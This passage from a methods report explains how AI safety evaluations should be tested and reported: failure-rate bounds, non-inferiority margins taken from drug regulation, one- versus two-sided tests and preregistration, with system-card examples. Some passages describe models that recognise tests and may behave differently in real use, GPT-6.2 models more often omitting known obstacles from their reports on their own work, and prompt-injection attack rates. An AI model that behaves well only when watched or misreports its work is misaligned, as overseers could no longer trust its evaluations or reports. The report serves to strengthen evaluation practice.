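One failure in 300 attempts raises the one-sided upper bound on the failure rate from 1.0% to 1.6%. The testers would then need 473 attempts in total, with no further failures, to rule out a failure rate of 1%.

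Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures how strongly a clean result favors a given harm rate over one twice as high. With 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench collection of harmful requests, a clean result is about 14 times as probable at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%. It is only 1.3 times as probable at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it is very weak evidence for the lower rate. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare catastrophic ones.

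Better testers can provide more evidence than extra prompts. In Kaur's example, a red team would break 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of safe ones. If it tries once to break a model and fails, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. An ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about a 0.1% harm rate. But if the team breaks safe models as often as dangerous ones, its failure provides no evidence either way.

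#### What the bound assumes

The formula treats the 300 attempts as independent. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) warns that a model's outputs are not always independent. Suppose testers collect ten answers to each of 30 prompts, and each prompt either always or never produces a harmful answer. They then have only 30 independent observations, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 9.5%.

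The test prompts must also represent the use that the claim covers. Ordinary users might send similar prompts, but attackers search for prompts that work and can keep trying. Even if an attacker's prompts were no better than the testers', a model that failed on 1% of independent attempts would give the attacker a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. A low limit on the failure rate per attempt can therefore still leave a high risk from a persistent attacker.

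Larger samples can't solve the problem of a model that recognises tests. If the model behaves well whenever it detects a test, testers could record no failures in a million attempts and still learn little about how it behaves in use. Kaur points out that when a model follows a single strategy during testing, that strategy limits how much all the tests together can reveal.

If the grader misses one harmful answer in five, the upper bound on the true rate of harmful answers after 300 apparently clean attempts rises from about 1.0% to 1.25%.

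Some Bayesians object to relying on the upper bound. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that using upper 95% bounds to be conservative can backfire when they are used in later calculations. After 300 clean attempts, a flat prior gives an average failure rate of 0.33%, so a planner who entered the upper bound of 1% as the expected rate would overstate it threefold. This objection applies to forecasts of the number of failures, but someone who wants to know how high the rate could plausibly be still needs the bound.

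### How drug regulators use margins

Drug developers use non-inferiority trials when a new treatment has another advantage, such as a shorter course, and only needs to be about as effective as the old one. The CAP-IT trial tested lower doses and shorter courses of the antibiotic amoxicillin in children with pneumonia, with a margin of 8 percentage points. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026), which cites the trial to put its own margin in context, gives the trial's difference as 0.1 points, with a 90% interval from −3.8 to 3.9. The upper limit of a 95% interval would have been about 4.7, also well inside the margin.

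#### The margins for diabetes drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used the same method for safety after concern that the diabetes drug rosiglitazone might cause heart attacks. The FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) asked makers of new drugs for type 2 diabetes to compare the rate of heart attacks, strokes and other major cardiovascular events with that in a control group. The FDA judged the result by the upper limit of the two-sided 95% interval for the risk ratio.

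| Upper limit for the risk ratio | What the company had to do |
|---|---|
| 1.8 or more | Gather more safety data before applying for approval |
| Between 1.3 and 1.8 | Usually run a further trial after approval, to show that the limit is below 1.3 |
| Below 1.3 | Usually nothing more on cardiovascular risk |

The second margin takes far more data. If a drug has no effect on risk and the two groups are equal in size, the number of events needed for 90% power is about

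4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln M)²

which is 122 for a margin of 1.8 and 611 for a margin of 1.3. The two stages allowed a drug to reach patients before the larger number of events had occurred.

The FDA added that an estimated risk ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper limit were below 1.8. The lower limit would then be above 1.25, because the interval is roughly symmetric on a logarithmic scale. The drug would pass the reversed test while showing a significant increase in risk. The upper limit alone would not show that increase, so a safety report needs both limits even when the test uses only one.

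The FDA withdrew the 2008 document and its margins in a 2020 draft guidance, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus*, because none of the trials that companies ran to rule out harm had found a higher risk of ischemic events, such as heart attacks, and some had found a lower one. RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reported that these findings led the FDA to approve Jardiance and Victoza for reducing the risk of cardiovascular death.

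The FDA proposed replacing the margins with minimum numbers of patients, including at least 1,500 who had taken the drug for a year. By the rule of three, if none of them had a particular side effect, its one-year risk would be at most 0.2%. This works for side effects that hardly ever occur without the drug, but not for heart attacks, which diabetes patients also have without it. When a specific concern arises, the FDA still expects some companies to collect enough events to exclude a meaningful risk.

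#### Switching between superiority and non-inferiority

Researchers sometimes want to change a trial's question after seeing the results. *Points to Consider on Switching Between Superiority and Non-Inferiority* (2000), from the European Medicines Agency (then EMEA), treats a switch from superiority to non-inferiority differently from the reverse.

A researcher who planned to show that a treatment is not much worse may go on to claim that it is better, provided the 95% interval also excludes zero. The second claim needs no correction, because the interval can't exclude zero without also excluding the margin. In the 500-prompt comparison, the 95% interval excludes the 1-point margin but not zero, so the evaluator could not make the stronger claim.

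The opposite change is much harder to justify. If a trial fails to show that a treatment is better, researchers may want to claim that it is at least not much worse. EMEA accepted this claim if the protocol already contained a suitable margin, but expected that researchers could rarely justify one afterwards.

The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), which would replace the 2000 document, is stricter. It calls switching from superiority to non-inferiority after a trial has started "rarely acceptable". It also says researchers should plan any switch from non-inferiority to superiority in advance, because an unplanned one can raise the false-positive rate when a trial tests several outcomes.

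The draft also explains why carelessness is more dangerous in a non-inferiority trial. If patients skip their pills or doctors measure the outcome badly, the two groups look more alike. That makes it harder to show that a treatment is better but easier to show that it is not much worse. In an AI evaluation, weak prompts, unskilled testers and a grader that misses harmful answers can have the same effect.

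The agency prefers to include a third group that receives a placebo, to check whether the trial can detect a difference known to exist. An AI evaluator could similarly run the prompts on a model already known to give harmful answers. If the test can't distinguish that model from a safer one, its failure to find a difference between two new versions is weak evidence that they are equally safe.

### Choosing the margin after seeing the data

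EMEA observed that a researcher who sets the margin after seeing the data can always conclude non-inferiority. Suppose the new version in the 500-prompt comparison had newly failed on 26 prompts and fixed 14, giving an upper limit of 4.5 points. An evaluator who then declared 5 points tolerable could report that the new version had passed its safety test, even though a planned one-sided test for worsening would have been significant.

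A less extreme change also makes the test much less reliable. Suppose harmful answers truly rise by 1 point, the margin the evaluator originally had in mind, and the standard error is 1.26 points. The table gives the chance that the evaluator declares the new version acceptable.

| Margin the evaluator ends up using | Chance of declaring the new version acceptable |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 5% |
| 2 points | 20% |
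| 3 points | 48% |
| 4 points | 77% |

A late choice of direction can at most double the false-positive rate. A late choice of margin has no such ceiling.

A margin fixed in advance can also be too lenient. Under the draft European guideline, researchers should not pick a margin merely because a feasible trial can meet it, but should admit that they cannot show what they need to. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* comes close to this problem, since its preregistered margin of 2 points is also the smallest that its paired comparisons can show. Losses can also add up if each version is compared only with its predecessor. If every new version may be up to 1 point less safe than the last, the model could be 10 points less safe than the original after ten updates.

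*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tests whether the software around a model changes its safety scores. Its equivalence test uses a margin of 2 points in either direction because the researchers thought this was the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. Only 4 of 12 comparisons had a 90% interval entirely within the margin. For one type of software, the overall difference was statistically significant (p = 0.017) but small enough to count as equivalent.

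*PRISM* (2026), a study of methods that alter a model's internal activity, reports a margin of 7 points that a reviewer suggested after the researchers had seen the main results. All five intervals fell within that margin, but the researchers rightly labelled the finding exploratory and said that nobody had independently established 7 points as negligible.

#### Reporting the bound instead

An evaluator who can't justify a margin can report the upper limit and let readers apply their own margins. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what models can report about their own computation, gives the tightest margin its data support instead of choosing one.

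*Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (Koobs and Koning, 2026) argues that this should be the standard method. If the evaluator fixes the confidence level at 95% beforehand, the upper limit will exceed the true effect at least 95% of the time. A regulator can then use the limit to calculate the worst plausible loss from approving the model, even if that loss rises gradually with the amount of harm instead of jumping at one margin.

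Evaluators can say with 95% confidence that harmful answers rose by less than 4.5 points without calling a 4.5-point rise acceptable. Critics say that such a bound lacks the rigour of a test, which is a good objection to calling the result a passed test but doesn't make the bound wrong. Harlan Campbell and Paul Gustafson pointed out in 2021 that a test always rejects a margin taken from the same data. Tie-Hua Ng calculated in 2003 that an identical repeat of the experiment would reject that margin only half the time.

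The evaluator still can't look at the limits for several confidence levels and report the most attractive one. Koobs and Koning offer a method that allows this, but it gives a looser bound at any single level. The method uses e-values, which are measures of evidence that average at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true.

### When missing a danger costs more than a false alarm

OpenAI points out that a missed risk may be much worse than a false alarm, but this is a reason to raise α, not to choose a one-sided test. In its trial, an uncorrected one-sided 5% test would have missed a true uplift of half a standard deviation 46% of the time. Raising α to 20% would have cut this to about 18%. A two-sided test with an α of 40% would have missed it just as often, because half of that α, also 20%, is in the direction of harm.

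Whether the higher α is worth it also depends on how likely the danger is. Suppose that a missed danger costs ten times as much as a false alarm, and that the model gives either this much uplift, with probability q, or none. Measured in false alarms, the expected costs are

- α = 5%: 10 × 0.46 × q + 0.05 × (1 − q)
- α = 20%: 10 × 0.18 × q + 0.20 × (1 − q)

The higher α is better if q is above about 5%. Below that, the harm from the extra false alarms outweighs the benefit of catching more dangers.

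Reversing the null hypothesis also reverses the two errors.

| | Test for harm | Reversed test |
|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | There is no harm | The harm is at least as large as the margin |
| Missing a danger | False negative | False positive |
| Raising a false alarm about a safe model | False positive | False negative |
| How to miss fewer dangers with the same data | Raise α | Lower α |

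An evaluator who worries most about missed dangers should therefore use a higher α when testing for harm and a lower one when testing for safety. In a reversed test, lowering α can require fairly few additional attempts. For example, to rule out a failure rate of 1%, testers need 299 attempts without a failure at an α of 5%, and 459 at an α of 1%.

No choice of α can make up for a missing margin. OpenAI found it difficult to say how much extra access to information about biological threats would be dangerous, and expected the answer to change as laboratory technology becomes easier to obtain. The FDA could base its margins on heart attacks and strokes, which doctors can count, but nobody can count biological attacks in the same way. Until regulators agree on a margin, evaluators can publish the upper limit with its confidence level, so that regulators can later apply a margin to those results.

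## How should a claimed safety gain be specified and reported?

Anyone who claims a safety gain should say before the evaluation which measure they will use and which direction counts as better. They should publish the size of the change with a two-sided 95% interval, and the test should normally be two-sided at the 5% level. Developers' recent reports on new models meet some of these conditions, but readers still have to work out much of this themselves.

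### What a test for improvement leaves out

A one-sided test for improvement gives the same result for a model that has become worse as for one that hasn't changed. The figures in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, show how large a decline such a test could miss. Anthropic compared Sonnet 5 with its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, in two settings. One was the API, the interface for software developers, without a system prompt (the standing instructions a product gives a model). The other used the system prompt from Anthropic's claude.ai app.

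The changes and intervals below follow from Anthropic's ± figures, assuming that these are 95% margins and that the two models' errors are independent.

| Measure | Setting | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers to harmful requests | API | 97.71% | 96.65% | −1.06 (−1.26 to −0.86) |
| | claude.ai | 98.29% | 99.20% | +0.91 (0.78 to 1.04) |
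| Refusals of benign requests (lower is better) | API | 0.40% | 0.59% | +0.19 (0.12 to 0.26) |
| | claude.ai | 0.99% | 1.54% | +0.55 (0.42 to 0.68) |
| Appropriate conduct in child-safety conversations | API | 92% | 88% | −4 (−8 to 0.2) |
| | claude.ai | 85% | 96% | +11 (7 to 15) |
| Appropriate conduct in conversations about suicide and self-harm | API | 74% | 63% | −11 (−24 to 2) |
| | claude.ai | 82% | 90% | +8 (−2 to 18) |

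A one-sided 5% test for improvement would find two significant results among the eight, the claude.ai figures for harmful requests and for child safety. It would label the other six "no significant improvement", although three are clear declines. Sonnet 5 refused more benign requests in both settings, and its rate of harmful answers through the API rose from 2.29% to 3.35%. Anthropic published all eight results and discussed the declines. It traced most of the rise in harmful answers to conversations about illegal drugs, in which advice on reducing harm sometimes included specific doses.

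For child safety through the API, whether the change is significant at the 0.05 level depends on whether the test is one-sided or two-sided. The fall of 4 points has a z of about 1.85, so the p-value is about 0.03 in a one-sided test for worsening and 0.06 in a two-sided test. Anthropic described the result as within the margin of error. It reported percentages as whole numbers, and rounding alone could move either p-value across 0.05.

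Readers of such tables often check whether the two models' intervals overlap, as they do here (89% to 95% for Sonnet 4.6 and 85% to 91% for Sonnet 5). This check is stricter than it looks, because when the two margins are equal, the intervals stop overlapping only at a z of 2.77 (a two-sided p-value of 0.006). A real worsening can therefore go unnoticed unless the developer reports an interval for the difference itself.

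Anthropic called the 11-point fall in conversations about self-harm a "non-statistically significant regression" and gave no p-value beside the phrase. Anthropic's margins of error imply a p-value of about 0.11 in a two-sided test and 0.055 in a one-sided test for worsening. Readers need the interval, which runs from a fall of 24 points to a rise of 2, to see that this test was too small to support much of a conclusion.

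A single overall verdict can hide as much as a one-sided test. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures. It also judged Sonnet 5's alignment risk to be very low, but higher than that of previous Sonnet models. Both can be true, since risk also depends on what a model can do and how widely people rely on it. But the risk rating is an expert judgment without a test or an interval. Its baseline also differs between the summary, which compares Sonnet 5 with earlier Sonnet models, and the detailed discussion, which compares it with all models released before Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model.

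In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported similarly mixed results. The two new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A developer who tested only for fewer improper actions could have correctly reported a safety gain, and readers would not have learned that the models' reports on their own work had become less reliable.

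OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), in highlights quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), describes both models as performing "similarly" to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations and as "more likely to omit known obstacles". The highlights give no figures for either claim. "Similarly" is a claim of equivalence, so it needs a margin.

### When a rise and a fall can both count as progress

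Even without running a one-sided test, an evaluator can choose the direction after seeing the data. On some measures, either a rise or a fall could be called progress, so the evaluator can wait for the result before defining "better".

| Measure | How to present a rise | How to present a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | The model is more careful | The model is more helpful |
| Spoken awareness of being tested | The model is more open about its suspicions | The model's behaviour in tests is more natural |
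| Questions the model declines to answer | The model guesses less | The model knows more |
| Score on a hacking benchmark | The model is more useful to defenders | The model is less useful to attackers |

Spoken awareness is the hardest of these to interpret. In Anthropic's audit of simulated conversations, Sonnet 5 remarked in about 6% of transcripts that it might be in a test, more often than earlier models. Anthropic considers this concerning, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use. A lower rate would not necessarily be better, because a model that stops mentioning its suspicions may still have them. Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of evaluations, "including silently".

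Anthropic also used probes to look for signs of awareness in the model's internal activity, and asked the model afterwards how likely each transcript was to be a test. Compared with Claude Mythos 5, Sonnet 5 was about equally aware according to the probes and less aware according to its own ratings. An evaluator who had not defined progress beforehand could count either a rise or a fall on any of the three measures as progress, which gives six ways to find it.

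On CyberGym, a benchmark on which models try to reproduce known software vulnerabilities, Sonnet 5 succeeded on 52.7% of tasks and Sonnet 4.6 on 65.2%. Anthropic reported this as lower capability, but another developer might have called it a safety gain. Even an unchanged score is open to interpretation. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's similar alignment scores as a sign of losing ground, because he expects evaluations to become more misleading and the challenges to become harder.

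Doubling the p-value does not correct for choosing which direction counts as "better" after seeing the data, because that choice can mislead even when the difference is real. Suppose new training changes the refusal rate by three standard errors. A two-sided 5% test will detect the change about 85% of the time, so an evaluator who can call either direction better will report progress that often, whether the rate rose or fell. With more prompts, this figure approaches 100%. An evaluator who had named the good direction beforehand would almost never report progress if the rate moved the other way.

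When a higher score is better in some cases and worse in others, the usual remedy is to split the measure into parts that each have one good direction. Anthropic uses separate sets of harmful and benign requests, and counts refusals as a fault only on the benign set. In its audit charts, arrows mark the measures for which one direction is clearly better.

Splitting leaves open how to weigh the parts. In the claude.ai setting, Sonnet 5's rate of harmful answers to harmful requests was 0.91 percentage points lower, and its rate of refusing sensitive but benign requests was 0.55 points higher. If users sent 100 such benign requests for every harmful one, the new model would refuse about 60 more benign requests for each harmful answer it prevented. Developers would disagree about whether that is a gain, so the evaluator should state, before seeing the figures, how many extra refusals it would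 accept to prevent one harmful answer.

A combined score can fix the weight of each outcome in advance. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, Anthropic subtracts the share of wrong answers from the share of right ones and counts a declined question as zero. Sonnet 5 declined 26.6% of the questions, more than any earlier model in the comparison, and had the lowest share of right answers, 46.9%. But it gave fewer wrong answers than Sonnet 4.6 (26.5% against 35.0%), so its net score rose from 0.14 to 0.20. Right answers fell by about 2 percentage points and wrong answers by 8.5, so the change is an improvement if the harm of a wrong answer is more than about a quarter of the benefit of a right one.

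### What to write down before the run

The plan can be short. The one below is for comparing two model versions on 500 harmful prompts, with a second measure to detect excessive refusals.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Main measure | Share of 500 harmful prompts that get a harmful answer, according to a grader who doesn't know which version wrote it |
| Comparison | New version against old version, on the same prompts and with the same settings |
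| What counts as better | Fewer harmful answers |
| Null hypothesis | A changed prompt is as likely to be a new failure as a fix |
| Margin | A rise of 1 percentage point, with the reason for tolerating that much |
| Test | Exact McNemar test, two-sided, α = 5% |
| Sample size | 500 prompts, giving slightly less than 50% power if the true fall is 2.4 points |
| Other measures | Refusals of 500 benign prompts, where fewer is better; the evaluator will publish both results |
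| If harmful answers rise | "Harmful answers rose by X points (95% interval Y to Z)", in the summary as well as the main text |

If the evaluator had written down the sample size, they would have seen that a test with 500 prompts would probably miss a real improvement of 2.4 points. They could then have collected more prompts or accepted beforehand that the result might be unclear.

A claimed safety gain needs a fair comparison as well as a sound test. Anthropic measured how well Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. The automated attacker had trained on a set of earlier models that included Sonnet 4.6. In coding tasks with extended reasoning switched on, its attacks succeeded 12.71% of the time against Sonnet 4.6 and 0.31% of the time against Sonnet 5. Anthropic notes that the attacker's training makes the two figures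 not directly comparable. Such a design favours the new model even if the two are equally robust, and the bias would not show up in a p-value. Training the attacker on both models or on neither would be fairer.

Evaluators also have to run the old model again whenever the test changes. Anthropic updates its prompts regularly and warns that scores for older models may differ from those in earlier system cards. When it changed the model that conducts its behavioural audit, it left Mythos 5 out of the comparison because the earlier results were no longer comparable and it could not test Mythos 5 again.

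The evaluator should list every measure in the plan. Anthropic's behavioural audit, for example, scores each model on 54 measures. If two models did not differ on any of them, two-sided tests at the 5% level would still find 2.7 differences on average, and half of these would look like improvements. A developer who published only the improvements would therefore usually have at least one to report. To prevent this, the evaluator should also name one or two main measures in the plan and state how they will correct for the number of other measures.

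A summary can be more favourable than the full results even when a developer publishes everything. Before releasing the Sonnet 5 document, Anthropic asked Claude Mythos Preview to compare a draft of the document's alignment section with internal discussions. The model wrote that the section was fair overall, but that the internal list of declines in narrow categories of harm was broader than the prose conveyed. A chart showed the full set. If the plan requires the summary to include every significant decline, nobody has to choose which ones to mention after seeing the results.

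Romero-Severson and colleagues would object to building a plan around a test. They argue that regulators do not currently face a "go/no-go" decision that needs a single answer, so studies of uplift should aim for rich description. Most of the plan still applies to a descriptive study. Researchers can state beforehand what they will measure and what they would count as help or hindrance, even if they never calculate a p-value.

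### The default test and its exceptions

The default should be a two-sided 5% test that puts 2.5% in each direction. This is equivalent to running two one-sided tests at 2.5% each, and the evaluator can conclude "safer", "less safe" or "unclear". Most claims of a safety gain fail the criterion for a one-sided test because readers would respond differently to a worsening than to no change.

A one-sided or unequal test is reasonable in four situations, if the evaluator writes it into the plan:

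- **Screening for harm.** If a false alarm leads only to another check, as in Amazon's tests of altered models, a one-sided 5% test for worsening is acceptable.
- **Showing that a model is not much worse.** The reversed test with a margin is one-sided by design. At 2.5% it matches the ordinary 95% interval, so readers can check it at a glance.
- **No failures in a series of attempts.** The evaluator can give the one-sided 95% upper bound and label it as one-sided.
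- **A worsening that matters more than an improvement.** The evaluator can divide the 5% unequally, for example 4% for worsening and 1% for improvement. The new version is then less safe if z passes 1.75 in the direction of harm, and safer only if z passes 2.33 in the other direction.

None of these exceptions lets a developer claim an improvement at a lower threshold than the default.

### How to prove that the plan came first

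A plan protects readers only if they can verify its date. Public registries such as the Open Science Framework and the American Economic Association's trial registry store each plan with the time they received it. The evaluator can still change the plan, but the change gets its own date, as it did when Hong and colleagues switched tests.

Teams that work in code can record the plan in Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to software. Git labels each saved version, or commit, with a hash, a long string of characters calculated from the contents, the date and the preceding version. Changing one word of the plan changes the hash of that commit and every later one. However, the author can set the date to anything. To prove that the plan existed before the first run, the evaluator should by then have uploaded the commit to a server that someone else controls or sent the hash to an outsider.

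A hash also lets an evaluator commit to a plan without revealing it, which is useful when the prompts are dangerous or would leak into training data. But an evaluator could hash two plans, one in which a higher refusal rate counts as better and one in which it counts as worse, and later reveal only the one that matches the result. Depositing every plan with the same outsider guards against this, because the outsider can confirm how many there were.

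Registration proves that the plan existed by a certain date, but the evaluator may already have seen results by then. This is a real concern when the evaluator is the developer, because developers test their models repeatedly during training. Anthropic, for instance, ran its alignment tests on Sonnet 5 throughout the later stages of training. A developer who has watched the refusal rate rise for weeks can still register a prediction that it will rise. The best protection is for an outside party to hold back a set of new prompts until the developer has registered the plan. If that is impractical, the developer should list the earlier runs in the plan.

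*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a set of recommendations from May 2026, distinguishes levels of openness about study plans. At the lowest level, researchers disclose whether they registered a plan, and at the next, they share it. At the third, an independent party confirms that the plan was complete and was timestamped before data collection. A safety claim that will influence a decision to release a model should reach the third level. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 document includes a change log, which helps readers track later corrections, but a log that starts at publication can't show what the developer planned before the tests.

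### What to report

The report should give the estimate in plain units, the counts behind it, and a two-sided 95% interval for the difference. It should also give the exact p-value, labeled "one-sided" or "two-sided", and include every measure in the plan and any departure from the plan, with its date. For the 500-prompt comparison, this fits in one paragraph. The figures for benign prompts are invented for illustration.

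> The new version gave harmful answers to 48 of 500 harmful prompts (9.6%) and the old version to 60 (12.0%), a fall of 2.4 percentage points (95% interval: from a fall of 4.9 to a rise of 0.1). The new version stopped giving harmful answers to 26 prompts and started giving them to 14 others (exact McNemar test, two-sided p = 0.081). The evaluators registered a two-sided 5% test before running either version. By that test, the result does not establish a safety gain, but it rules out a rise of 1 point or more, the margin set in their plan. The new version refused 15 of 500 benign prompts and the old version 11, a rise of 0.8 points (95% interval: from a fall of 0.7 to a rise of 2.3; two-sided p = 0.42). The evaluators tested no other measures and made no changes to the plan.

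The paragraph would need few changes if the new version had fixed 14 prompts and newly failed on 26. Harmful answers would have risen from 60 to 72. The p-value would be the same, and the interval would run from a fall of 0.1 percentage points to a rise of 4.9. The evaluators would write that the result does not establish that the new version is worse, but is compatible with a rise of almost 5 percentage points.

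Developers use "significant" to mean either statistically significant or large. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI called the model "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 5 "does not increase overall alignment risk significantly", which can only mean "by much", since it ran no statistical test of overall risk. Writers can avoid this confusion by keeping "significant" for test results and using "large" or "small" for everything else.

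Bold type can also suggest a finding that the data don't support. In its prompt-injection tables, Anthropic bolds the lowest attack rate in each column and warns that this ignores the margin of error. In coding tasks, Sonnet 5's 0.31% and Mythos 5's 0.45% correspond to 7 and 8 vulnerable scenarios out of 40, a difference of only one scenario. The bolding is decided by the observed results, so it only describes the table, and readers should look to the interval for evidence of a difference.

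### How to read a one-sided p-value without a plan

If researchers report a one-sided p-value and no dated plan shows that they chose the direction before seeing the data, readers should double the p-value. This may be unfair to researchers who did choose the direction first, but they could have avoided the problem with little effort by registering their plan.

A one-sided p-value above 0.5 means that the effect went against the prediction or was close to zero. Readers can convert it to a two-sided p-value by subtracting it from 1 and doubling the result, so 0.99 becomes 0.02. This works for z-tests and t-tests but can fail badly for exact tests on small counts. With 14 fixes and 26 new failures, the one-sided p-value for improvement is 0.981. The shortcut gives 2 × 0.019 = 0.038, but the correct two-sided p-value is 0.081, because 1 − p leaves out the probability of the observed result itself.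 For small counts, readers should recalculate the p-value from the numbers of fixes and new failures.

Many reports don't label their p-values as one-sided or two-sided. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares past studies of whether AI helps people create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. It summarises a 2024 exercise by the research organisation RAND, in which 15 small teams worked with or without a language model, as "no significant uplift (p = 0.64)". If that p-value is two-sided, the teams with AI may have done slightly better or slightly worse. If it comes from a one-sided test for uplift, they probably did slightly worse. The uplift isn't significant in either case, but a reader who wants to combine the study with others needs to know the direction of the difference.

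Readers can usually calculate the two-sided p-value from a 95% interval. Dividing the interval's width by 3.92 gives the standard error, and dividing the estimate by the standard error gives z. For the 500 prompts, the interval is 5.0 points wide, so the standard error is about 1.28, z is about 1.9 and the two-sided p-value is about 0.06. For a ratio, such as a risk ratio, the calculation uses the logarithms of the estimate and both limits. Some studies report too little for this calculation. The same comparison of past studies lists "none reported" under statistical methods for Anthropic's 2025 laboratory trial with eight people.

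Doubling a one-sided p-value corrects only for choosing the direction after seeing the data. Researchers who also tried several measures or excluded some of the data need a larger correction, and readers usually can't tell how large it should be.

### Which guidelines address the number of sides

ICH E9, the drug regulators' 1998 guideline, still gives the clearest instruction on one-sided and two-sided tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological risks, is mainly about tests of models. It points out that the field has no reporting standards of its own for trials with human participants, so it refers AI researchers to existing ones, including trial registries, the SPIRIT guidelines for study protocols, the CONSORT guidelines for reporting results, and ICH E9.

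Under CONSORT 2025, the current edition of the guidelines for reporting clinical trials, researchers should report an effect size with its precision, such as a 95% interval, for each main and secondary outcome. Readers can then recover the two-sided result whether the researchers chose a one-sided or a two-sided p-value. Under a 2012 extension for non-inferiority trials, researchers should also state whether the interval is one-sided or two-sided. Developers who claim that a new model is "comparable" to an old one could adopt that item unchanged.

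*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* contains 33 guidelines for experiments that compare people with and without AI. Its main text doesn't discuss one-sided or two-sided tests, but it does point out that a treatment effect can be negative, zero or positive, whereas "uplift" implies an improvement. Researchers who plan an "uplift trial" may default to a one-sided test because of the name. The paper's suggested wording for results avoids this problem by using "estimated change" for the effect of access to AI, reported with its interval.

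The same guidelines set α at 0.005 for new causal claims, on the grounds that false positives set bad precedents in a young field. They also call for exact p-values and graded terms such as "suggestive" and "strong". The 0.005 level is ambiguous unless the report states whether the test is one-sided or two-sided, because it requires a z of 2.58 in a one-sided test and 2.81 in a two-sided one. The two-sided version needs about 70% more data than a two-sided 5% test for the same 80% power, or about 1,830 prompts instead of 1,080 in the prompt comparison. The extra data is worth collecting to support a claim that a model is safer. For a claim that a model is dangerous, the stricter level would make real harm easier to miss, so an evaluator who adopts it should apply it only to claims of improvement.

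NIST's February 2026 report on statistical models helps an evaluator decide whether the interval should cover only the test's fixed prompts or prompts of that kind in general. Patricia Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run uplift trials, and found that rapidly changing models, users' uneven skill with AI and loosely controlled settings make the results hard to interpret. These problems can also bias the result in one direction. For example, if people in the group without AI secretly use it, the trial will understate the uplift. Researchers should therefore state in the plan how they will check who used AI.
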